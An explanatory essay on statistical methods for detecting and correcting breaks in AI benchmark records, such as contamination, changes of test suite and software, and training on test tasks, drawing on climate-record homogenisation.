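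Finally, a break must be large compared with the noise to be detected. In Zhu's data, scores typically differ by 0.45 on the logit scale from the value predicted from a model's capability, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.64. With four models on each side, as in the table, a real jump of 0.5 would be only 1.1 times its standard error. The analyst would need about 25 models on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, or about 14 if the comparison used the average of nine other benchmarks. Those numbers assume that the date of the leak is known, and searching for it takes more data. The models must also have scores on the same benchmarks. Zhu's table has 782 models and 64 benchmarks, which could form about 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, but fewer than 8% of those pairs have a score.

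Benchmark records are easier to check than weather station records in one respect, because an evaluator can still run an old open model on a new test, while nobody can measure the temperature of 1950 again with a second thermometer.

### Differential functioning

Examination boards use a version of the break test on individual questions. A question shows differential functioning if it is easier or harder for one group than their overall ability predicts. For example, a word problem about cricket may favour pupils who know the game over equally good mathematicians who don't. Examiners detect this by comparing the results on that question of pupils from the two groups who have the same overall ability.

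With AI records, the groups are older and newer models, and a whole benchmark takes the place of the question. The score *s* of a model with capability *θ* follows

ln(*s*/(1−*s*)) = *a*(*θ* − *d* − *γc*) + noise,

where *a* is the benchmark's slope, *d* is its difficulty, and *c* is 0 for the older group and 1 for the newer. If the benchmark is equally hard for equally capable models from both groups, *γ* is zero. In the example with one leak, *γ* for benchmark A is −0.5, because A became that much easier for newer models. This is the same quantity as the jump in A − B. The analyst fits the equation once with *γ* fixed at zero and once with *γ* free, and checks whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain.

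This approach handles missing scores better than subtraction does, because two models don't need to have taken the same pair of benchmarks, as long as each has taken enough to estimate *θ*. But the analyst has to choose the groups in advance, whereas Alexandersson's test searches for the date of the break.

Both methods fail when several benchmarks leak, because the leaks also raise the capability estimate against which each benchmark is judged. Suppose leaks make newer models look 0.5 more capable on A and B, but C has no leak. Averaging the three raises those models' estimated capability by 0.33. A and B then look only 0.17 too easy, while C looks 0.33 too hard, so the clean benchmark deviates most. Test developers often drop suspicious questions from the ability estimate and repeat the analysis, which works if most of the original questions were sound.

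### An audit of ten anchor benchmarks

Zhu applied this test to the capability scale behind the AI price index described at the start. The scale rests on 4,605 scores for 782 models. Ten benchmarks serve as anchors. Both older and newer models have scores on them, which links the two groups. To qualify, a benchmark needed at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024, and still had to distinguish the later models from one another. Zhu fitted the anchors first, held their difficulties and slopes fixed, and placed everything else relative to them. This keeps new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but it also means that any defect in an anchor affects the whole record.

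The main test, which Zhu registered in advance, compares models released before a benchmark's publication with models released after it. The earlier models couldn't have trained on the benchmark's questions, so they are a clean comparison group. This comparison wasn't possible for seven of the ten anchors, which are older than nearly every model in the data. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond, from November 2023, had seven scores from earlier models, the math benchmark GSM8K had one, and the other five, from 2018 to 2021, had none. An evaluator could fill the gap for GPQA Diamond by running more old open models, but hardly any capable language models predate the oldest benchmarks. The problem comes from the choice of anchors, because the benchmarks with the longest history are the most useful links but have the fewest models from before their release.

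The test flagged all three of the other anchors: OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics), WeirdML and METR's time horizons. The arrival of reasoning models is a more natural explanation than leaks. All three benchmarks date from between December 2024 and March 2025, soon after the first reasoning models appeared, so comparing models from before and after a benchmark's release is roughly the same as comparing ordinary models with reasoning models. WeirdML is also the benchmark on which Epoch AI saw no acceleration. METR's task suite is mostly private, and its flag was the weakest of the three.

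A secondary test grouped models by calendar year of release. Scores bunch together near 100%, which can look like a shift between groups, so Zhu first allowed for a curved relation between capability and score. METR's horizons were left out because one group had too few scores. Of the remaining nine anchors, the test flagged six: GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU, the commonsense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and the school science test ARC. In each case, a shift that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times or less. Running nine tests makes chance results more likely, but not nearly enough to explain six this strong.

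Zhu calls the flags consistent with contamination but warns that models from different years differ in more than their exposure to the questions. One such difference is who reported the scores. Developers supplied most of the scores on five of the ten anchors, and the test flagged all five. It flagged only one of the three anchors that Epoch AI ran itself. If developers changed how they prompt their models or which results they publish, the effect would look the same as a leak. Zhu also reports probabilities without giving the direction of each shift. A growing leak should make a benchmark easier for newer models, so a shift the other way would need another explanation.

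The probabilities may also be too small because the test treats each score as independent evidence, but the five anchors with mostly developer-reported scores often have several scores for the same model. MMLU, for example, has 217 scores for 136 models.

Zhu tested how much the results depend on the six flagged benchmarks by refitting the scale without them and recomputing the yearly fall in the log of price at constant capability. Zhu handled the uncertainty in each model's capability in three ways. The point estimate ignores that uncertainty. Regression calibration pulls imprecise estimates toward the average of models that appeared in the same month. The plausible-values method, which Zhu had chosen in advance, repeats the calculation with random draws from each model's range of possible capabilities.

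| Method | All ten anchors (95% interval) | Without the flagged six (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.71) |
| Point estimate | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

At the point estimate, prices fell by 59% a year with all ten anchors and by 32% without the six. This is a reduction of 0.51 in the log rate, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.74, so noise in the prices can't explain it. With plausible values, the reduction is 0.17 and might be zero. Using plausible values is known to weaken the link between price and capability, here to about 0.6 of its strength, but Zhu doesn't claim to know which of the three methods is right.

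The smaller set of anchors isn't clean either, because it consists of MATH Level 5 (a set of hard competition problems) and the three benchmarks that the main test flagged. The list of exclusions came from the audit itself, so the slower price decline can't confirm that the six excluded benchmarks were contaminated.

### Why agreement on rankings does not protect a trend

The rankings of 496 models on the two versions of the scale have a correlation of 0.998, which still allows a typical model to move by about nine places. More importantly, a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are. If four models released six months apart have capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on one scale and 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 on another, the rankings agree perfectly, but progress averages 2 units a year on the first scale and 1.3 on the second.

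The distances between models on the capability scale affect the price index because they determine the estimated price of extra capability. Suppose two models are on sale in the same month, one for $2.70 and the other for $1, so their log prices differ by about 1. If the scale puts them one unit apart, a unit of capability is worth about 1 in log price. If it puts them two units apart, a unit is worth about 0.5. When the average model then improves by one unit at an unchanged price, the quality-adjusted log price falls by about 1 on the first scale and about 0.5 on the second.

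Zhu's index changed in this way. Average posted prices rose by 0.07 a year in logs whichever anchors he used, but at the point estimate, removing the six anchors cut the typical value of a unit of capability from 1.00 to 0.48. The contribution of better models therefore shrank from −0.96 a year to −0.46. The effect was largest early on. In the first 13-month window, the value of a unit was 1.24 with all the anchors and 0.27 without the six, compared with 0.63 and 0.49 in the last window.

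The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 units with all ten anchors and by 1.55 without the six, so the result above is not evidence that AI progress was half as fast as people thought. But because a unit is one standard deviation among the models, we can't tell from this comparison whether the entire scale had stretched. Checking that requires comparing the scale with something outside it.

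### Private tests and new questions as references

A shared leak, like the cold bias in the bucket measurements, shows up only beside a reference that doesn't share the error.

One option is to add a private benchmark P to the example in which A, B and C all leak. The differences A − P, B − P and C − P then each jump by 0.5, which reveals the shared leak. However, P appears in all three of the differences that moved, so an analyst who simply counted would wrongly identify it as the broken benchmark. The analyst has to decide beforehand that P is more trustworthy than the other three together, and justify that with evidence of how its owners kept it secret.

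Comparison with P can reveal only errors that don't also affect P. If developers train heavily on programming exercises that resemble both the public and the private tests, all the scores rise together. A token budget that is too small, or a server that runs the model badly, lowers them all together. If P covers a narrower subject than the public benchmarks, a real change in what developers train for can also change P's score without any leak.

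Newly written questions are uncontaminated when they first appear, but they have no past scores, so their difficulty is unknown until models with known capabilities have been tested on them. Writing a new batch every year therefore adds a possible break every year. New tests also come with new faults, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro.

### Loss on unseen text as a reference

Pretraining loss comes from an earlier stage than any benchmark score. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and the loss measures how well it does so on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each position, the evaluator looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes −ln *p*, and averages over the text:

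loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Lower is better, and the quantity also goes by the name of log-perplexity.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a loss series for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The series uses a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Pachocki proposed loss as a common measure on which AI companies could base safety standards.

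METR's staff fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

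As a reference, this series avoids most of the errors in a benchmark record. It has no prompt to tune, scaffold, refusals, answer key or automatic check to cheat, and current models have not reached a ceiling on it. The questions never went online, so if a new model's benchmark scores jump and its loss drops too, a leak is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The opposite case is harder to interpret, because loss misses everything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If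 those scores are on Epoch AI's index, the loss series missed about a year and a half of progress at the current rate.

An analyst who trusted loss as the reference in 2024 would have wrongly removed a real improvement from the capability records. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet the growth rate of Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Both records would therefore appear to have a break when compared with loss. Their agreement with each other is some evidence that the acceleration was real, but they can share errors, such as those from training on test-like tasks.

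In 2026 the discrepancy is in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss started falling seven times as fast as before, while November's best scores on Epoch AI's index were only at the upper edge of the range predicted from the earlier trend. The two series could both still be correct, because equal reductions in loss need not bring equal gains in capability.

The loss series can also have breaks. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not account for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a piece of code has a total loss of 900 over 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 900 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.00. The model would look worse by more than four years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, even though it predicts the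 code equally well. An uncorrected change like this would make the early part of OpenAI's series too flat and so exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It couldn't produce the steep fall after February unless the tokenizer changed again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

The held-out text has limits too. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The text is also entirely code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the choices behind better pretraining, and a developer who raised that share could lower the loss on code without improving the model as much on other text. Later models may also have trained on newer files from the same codebase that resemble the held-out ones, which would be a milder form of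 the leak that the series is supposed to avoid.

Even if the bend is real, it may reflect the history of one company. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, and the timing fits the bend. On this account, the steep fall is a catch-up that will end. METR should have included this explanation, which is at least as plausible as a lasting sevenfold acceleration, given how flat the earlier part of the series was.

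A second company's loss curve could help explain a bend in OpenAI's. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in December, and it also falls over time. If the companies use different text and tokenizers, the levels of the two curves aren't comparable, but the dates at which they bend are. An advance that both companies adopted should bend both curves, while a catch-up at OpenAI should leave no bend in Anthropic's.

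## Measuring each correction by running old and new methods together

Comparing benchmarks with one another misses any error they share, and an outside reference can have breaks of its own. Evaluators who change their methods can avoid both problems by running both the old and new methods on the same models. Climate scientists call this parallel measurement. A weather office that buys a new thermometer hangs it beside the old one and reads both, perhaps for a year. If the new one reads 0.3 °C lower on average, the office knows the size of the break without a statistical search.

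AI evaluators can often compare the old and new methods after a change, whereas a weather office has to plan the comparison in advance because it can't measure yesterday's weather again with a new instrument. A model is a file of numbers, so anyone who has kept a model from 2023 can give it a test written in 2026, and can repeat the comparison if the first one was too noisy. Some changes don't require new runs. METR corrected its statistical model in March 2026 by recomputing the horizons from results it already had, and an evaluator who changes the rule for counting cheating can rescore old transcripts.

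With a closed model, however, only the developer has the weights, and it typically stops serving the model after about sixteen months. Before OpenAI withdrew o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4, METR ran both on a new set of tasks, but only with its old software. An evaluator planning to change methods should therefore run both methods first on the models closest to retirement, even if newer ones are more interesting.

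### Two changes at once

METR launched its record, Time Horizon 1, in March 2025 and replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The number of tasks grew from 170 to 228. At the same time, METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, a system it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

The tasks changed more than those totals show. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 of the remaining 155, changing the task itself, its human completion time or both. The other 102 tasks stayed the same, making up 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy.

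METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old record. It skipped some because their developers had withdrawn them, and others because they had been far behind the best models at release and would hardly affect the trend. It also skipped GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

To measure how much the software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both software systems, and three models on the new tasks with both. Three models therefore have results for every combination of tasks and software.

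| Time horizon in minutes | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly moves. Switching o3 from Vivaria to Inspect lowers its horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raises it by 3% on the new ones. Switching it from the old tasks to the new ones raises its horizon by 23% on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect. If each change had a fixed effect, switching software would change the horizon by the same percentage on both sets of tasks. Either the software matters more on some tasks than on others, or noise accounts for part of the difference.

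On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 34% from the switch to Inspect and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 7%. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the five models lost 6%, with a 95% interval from a 33% loss to a 31% gain. Five models are therefore too few to rule out a substantial average effect. If other models vary as much as these do, an evaluator would need about a dozen models to detect an average shift of 25%, and about sixty to detect one of 10%.

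METR also ran a more sensitive test, comparing each model's success rates on the same task under both systems so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled out. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR thinks these two models work slightly better with Vivaria's scaffold, but it doesn't know why. Averaged across models, scores were higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and on Inspect for 31, but only three tasks differed by more than chance would explain. METR inspected the tasks with the largest differences and found no systematic cause.

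### Why one offset cannot join the two series

METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and noise, and only a small part to the software. It lists both an old and a new horizon for seven models.

| Model | Time Horizon 1 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
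| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A weather office can correct its old readings by subtracting 0.3 °C from each, but METR can't convert its old horizons with one number, because the new method didn't change them all by the same factor. The average change on a logarithmic scale is a fall of 4%. Applying that to every old value would make the average right but leave most individual models badly wrong. It would put GPT-4 1106 at 8.2 minutes, when the new method gives 3.6, and GPT-5 at 133 minutes, when the new method gives 214.

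A correction that depends on the horizon does better. It has the form

log₂ *H*(new) = *a* + *b* log₂ *H*(old),

where *H* is the horizon in minutes. A single offset is the special case *b* = 1. Fitting the equation to the seven pairs gives *b* ≈ 1.26 and *a* ≈ −1.5, and removes almost three quarters of the squared error that the single offset leaves. One doubling in the old series then corresponds to 1.26 doublings in the new one. For models released since 2023, the old doubling time was 165 days, and 165 divided by 1.26 is 131 days, the figure METR got from the new series. The match is partly luck, because METR's trend lines don't use the same models as this fit.

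This equation isn't good enough to convert individual values either, since it typically misses by a factor of about 1.3. It also depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. No model in the list had an old horizon between 8.5 and 56 minutes, so the correction could change gradually or jump within that gap.

The large shifts for GPT-4 may come from where its horizon falls on the scale of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model that solves half of the 4-minute tasks should solve nearly as many of the 20-minute ones. The task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is therefore poorly defined, and changing a few tasks can move it a long way. This would explain why GPT-4's horizon is unstable, but not why it went down for both versions.

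The software may also have mattered more for older models. METR ran GPT-4 0314 on Vivaria both times but ran GPT-4 1106 on Inspect the second time. GPT-4 1106's horizon shrank by an extra 35%, the same percentage by which GPT-4o's horizon shrank when METR moved it to Inspect with the old tasks. Each of these horizons is uncertain by about a factor of two, so the match could be a coincidence. It is still a reason not to assume that the effect was small for every model just because it was small on average.

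METR's explanation is that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no strict rules for choosing them. If so, part of the change comes from measuring different tasks, and neither series is wrong about its own tasks. Fixing a faulty scoring program does correct an error, however, and METR's comparison combines the two effects. An analyst could separate them by fitting each model's horizon on the 102 unchanged tasks, then on all 155 surviving tasks with their revisions, and then on the full new suite. The data METR has published for both versions should make this possible.

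### What the join does to the trend

A doubling time of 165 days means horizons grow 4.6-fold a year, and one of 131 days means they grow 6.9-fold. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, which is roughly how much the doubling time shortened, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, raising annual growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold. All these figures predate METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent horizons more than early ones and so slightly slowed the trend.

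Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A doubling time of 131 days would bring it to about 40 hours, and one of 89 days to more than 100. Cotra forecast 24 hours because the recent pace was unclear, but by March thought that was much too conservative.

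The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But as METR points out, that interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs. Luck in the choice of shared tasks affects both results and largely cancels in the difference between them, so a difference can be real even if it is smaller than the published intervals.

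METR had no new values for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which date from before 2023. It kept their old time horizons, joined them to the new horizons of later models, and fitted a trend line to the combined series. The doubling time of this trend is 196 days, the same as in the old series.

That agreement doesn't show that the join is sound, because the stitched series and the old one share the same three earliest values, and values at the ends of a line influence its slope most. If those three models had also lost half of their measured horizons on the new tasks, roughly as GPT-4 did, the true trend on those tasks would be steeper. A doubling every 196 days gives about 12.7 doublings from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Halving the early horizons would add one more and shorten the doubling time to about 182 days. This is only a rough bound on the error, because all 73 new tasks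 came from HCAST, one of METR's existing collections, while the oldest models' horizons depend mostly on a separate set of very short tasks. Those horizons might therefore have changed less.

The long-run rate is therefore fairly reliable, but the shape of the stitched record is not. METR lowered its estimate for GPT-4 0314 by 35% and left GPT-3.5's unchanged, so the measured gap between the two shrank by about 0.6 of a doubling. The record now shows slower progress before GPT-4 and faster progress after it, and METR found that a straight line fits the stitched series slightly worse. Part of any apparent speed-up in 2023 therefore comes from joining the versions. Doubling times calculated within one version don't have this problem.

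METR could still fill part of the gap. GPT-2 is freely available, but METR's current scaffold expects a model that can call tools. METR could use a simpler scaffold to run GPT-2 on both sets of tasks, along with a few later open models that also work with the current scaffold. Running the later models with both scaffolds would show how the simpler one affects the results.

Until an evaluator has converted the old values, it needs to keep results from different versions separate, which is easy to get wrong. After METR changed versions, the FAQ on its page of current estimates still gave GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That matches the 138 minutes in the old series, not the 214 minutes in the new one.

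### Adding much longer tasks

The January revision raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement didn't last, because by May the best models had passed the suite's 16-hour limit.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extended the record again with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of an account in MIT Technology Review, it found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. For example, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

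Joining very long tasks to an existing record is harder than revising tasks of ordinary length. GPT-4 would fail almost every task that takes a person a week, so running it on fifty of them would show almost nothing about which are harder. Only models that solve some of the new tasks and fail others help place them on the old scale, and the best of those models are beyond the range where the old suite works. The most useful links are models with horizons just below 16 hours, such as Claude Opus 4.6, though its horizon is very uncertain. As of May, METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, which leaves fewer models to choose from.

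Adding long tasks can also change the horizons of models that fail all of them. For example, METR's curve might give a model with a 2-hour horizon a 5% chance on a 40-hour task. If the evaluator adds fifty such tasks and the model solves none, the curve becomes steeper. This can move the point where it crosses 50%, which changes the model's horizon even though its results on the old tasks are the same. An evaluator can measure this effect by fitting each older model's curve twice, with and without the new tasks.

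More AI runs can't show whether the task lengths are right. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 before. The others depend on estimates. If experts estimate that a 20-hour task takes 40 hours, every model that solves it gets too much credit under both the old scaffold and the new one. Checking this requires having experts estimate a task's length and then timing someone doing it. That is affordable for tasks of an hour or two, but experts who estimate those well may be less accurate about tasks that take a week. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, but consistently misjudging long tasks would shift the horizons themselves.

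Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time it takes people, which could help here. If the longer tasks follow the same line as the shorter ones, a doubling of the horizon means about the same as before. If their difficulty levels off, as it does for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons will rise sharply as models reach the longer tasks.

The open-ended tasks belong in a separate record, at least for now. A program can't check whether an idea for a new evaluation is good, so people have to judge the results, and changing the judges could itself cause a break in the record. Results on the open-ended tasks also help to interpret the coding record. Newsroom America explains that developers use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer. Measured progress on checkable tasks may therefore partly reflect training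 for that kind of task.

### Giving every model the same training

Test-task training is harder to correct for than a change of software, because the developer does it before any evaluator sees the model. Nobody can rerun GPT-5's training without it, but an evaluator can give all the models the test-task training that some of them missed.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried this on 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023 because developers' reports from about then onward describe practices that resemble training for tests. Some developers mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining text, one rewrote text to look more like questions and answers, and others chose the mix of text that produced the best benchmark results. The researchers are concerned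 that these practices make models from different years hard to compare, though they don't regard any of them as cheating.

Newer models usually have more computing power behind them, so a simple comparison of averages would mix up two causes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's training compute *C* as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted

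score = *r* + *a* × max(0, log *C* − *k*) + *gN*.

Here *r* is the score from random guessing, and *k* is the log of the compute at which models start to beat that score. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *g* is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. It was 7 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 19 points on GSM8K, a math test.

They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, going through it three times. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems from two public collections. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both tests. Older models gained much more from the training than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points.

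Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than newer models outperformed older ones. This makes sense if every copy had trained for the test but only some of the newer models had. As before, training both groups on the task data removed the difference.

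The other experiment helps rule out leaked questions. On the science test ARC and the commonsense test HellaSwag, evaluators at the time usually compared how probable a model found the text of each answer. In that format, newer models had no clear advantage at equal compute. They did better when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with a letter for each option. A model that had memorized the questions should have done better in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

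After fine-tuning, scores still rose steadily with compute. If so much fine-tuning had simply hidden whatever differences the models had, large and small models should have converged too. But the older models may have learned some mathematics from the 600,000 math problems, in addition to the format of the test. The equal scores would then show that older models could catch up with relatively little extra compute, but not that they had been just as able before fine-tuning.

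A newer model with ten times the compute would still be well ahead after equal training, so the result also doesn't mean that AI had stopped improving. Equal training mostly removed the evidence that developers had become better at turning a given amount of compute into ability. The correction would lower the trend in a capability record without flattening it. The size of the correction for today's models is unknown, because the newest models in the study are several generations old.

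### Equal training without a training set

The results of equal training depend on which data the evaluator chooses. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small math model on 1,000 examples from each of several public collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. This variation is nearly as large as the 19-point effect the correction removed on GSM8K. Many tests also have no suitable training set.

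Wang and Heckel therefore developed a method that needs only one question with a known answer. Both of its stages use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and adjusts its weights to make such answers more likely. The model first trains on the solved question until it has learned what the task requires. It then trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. It writes many solutions to each question, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. If a model answers 42 in seven of sixteen attempts and no other answer comes up more than three times, the method rewards those seven attempts.

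The MATH500 score varied by less than one point when Wang and Heckel changed the question used in the first stage. To check whether the method merely fits the model to the test, they also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, where the scores were almost the same.

The main experiment compared Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math with versions that research groups had fine-tuned to reason better. According to the groups' own papers, the fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same two-stage training, the gap almost vanished, and the base model outperformed several of the fine-tuned ones. Part of the original gap may have come from prompts and settings, because the groups had tested their models differently. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned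 from the solutions of a much stronger model, kept its lead, which is evidence that the method doesn't erase every difference between models.

The second stage can strengthen mistakes as well as correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 20% of attempts but makes the same error in 30%. The most common answer is then wrong, and training pushes the model toward it. The corrected score is therefore closer to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right than to its original chance of success. Leaks also remain a problem, because memorized answers will often be the model's most common ones, and the method will reward them. Testing on the other half of the questions wouldn't expose this if both halves had leaked.

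### Whose scores were wrong

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that training for tests inflated the apparent progress of newer models, while Wang and Heckel, describing similar gaps, emphasize that ordinary testing underestimates models unfamiliar with a task. On a test of diagnosing real hospital patients, for instance, base models started with low scores and reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after the two-stage training.

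Suppose an older and a newer model with the same compute score 30% and 49%, and both score 60% after equal training. If the record is meant to measure what a model can do with good preparation, both original scores were too low, the older one by 30 points and the newer one by 11. If it is meant to measure ability without preparation for this kind of test, and the older model had none, the older score was right and the newer one was 19 points too high. Both corrections remove the 19-point gap between the models. As with homogenization, the comparison corrects the change between models but does not determine the correct level.

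For measuring mathematical reasoning, the unprepared models' scores are better described as too low. One solved example and a set of questions without answers can't teach a model much mathematics, so a base model that nearly catches up after seeing them must already have had most of the ability. This is less clear for models fine-tuned on 600,000 worked problems. For measuring performance in ordinary use, neither score is necessarily wrong, because people use a model without preparing it first and benefit if it already knows how to handle their task.

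If scores are too low by a shrinking amount or too high by a growing amount, AI capabilities appear to improve faster than they really do. Because both errors distort the trend in the same way, an evaluator can correct it without determining which models' scores were wrong.

The larger obstacle is access, because both methods change a model's weights, which outsiders can do freely only with open models. Some companies sell fine-tuning, but they decide which models to offer and how the training works, so an evaluator can't be sure that two companies' models received the same treatment. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also needed to know how much text each model had trained on to compare models at equal compute, and the leading companies rarely publish this.

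Putting solved examples in the prompt is not an adequate substitute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model five solved examples on MMLU and GSM8K, and the gaps of 7 and 19 points still appeared. An evaluator could measure the correction on open models and apply it to closed ones, but only by assuming that developers of both train for tests to the same extent. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do so more.

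The compute and tasks required are another barrier for records like METR's. Fine-tuning on short questions takes very little compute compared with pretraining, but practising on tasks that take a person a day or more would need many long runs per task and hundreds of additional tasks with reliable automatic checks. If METR used its own test tasks, it would also have to give them to whoever trains the model, so they would no longer be private.

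Developers are in a better position to make the correction. They know how much compute each model used, can keep the weights of retired models, and can train old and new versions on the same material. An outside auditor could choose that material after the newest model was finished, so that the developer couldn't prepare for it.

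## Testing the corrections and publishing the record

A correction can make a record worse, and in a real record nobody knows the true values to check it against. Climate scientists therefore test their correction methods on artificial records with known errors added. They also compare corrected readings with those from stations designed to need no correction.

### Blind trials on artificial records

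*Benchmarking monthly homogenization algorithms* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial that anyone could enter. Participants received artificial networks of 5, 9 or 15 weather stations, each with up to 100 years of monthly data that imitated real European records. Victor Venema generated the data alone, and the other participants didn't learn the true values until after the deadline.

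He inserted about five breaks per station per century, with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. In 30% of the networks, 30% of the stations also had a break at the same time, as happens when a weather service changes its equipment. One temperature station in ten had a gradual drift lasting 30 to 60 years, and half of these drifts ended with a sudden return to normal, as would happen if someone cut down a tree. Every network also had its own random long-term trend, because a method could have scored well by assuming a known one.

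Participants submitted 25 corrected datasets before the deadline and another 22 after Venema revealed the errors. The methods that compare stations with their neighbours usually improved the temperature data, but only the best of them improved the rainfall data. Automatic programs could do as well as people working by hand, and users' training mattered a great deal. The methods' ranking depended heavily on how Venema's team measured success. Counts of correctly detected breaks, which earlier trials had relied on, were not very informative by themselves.

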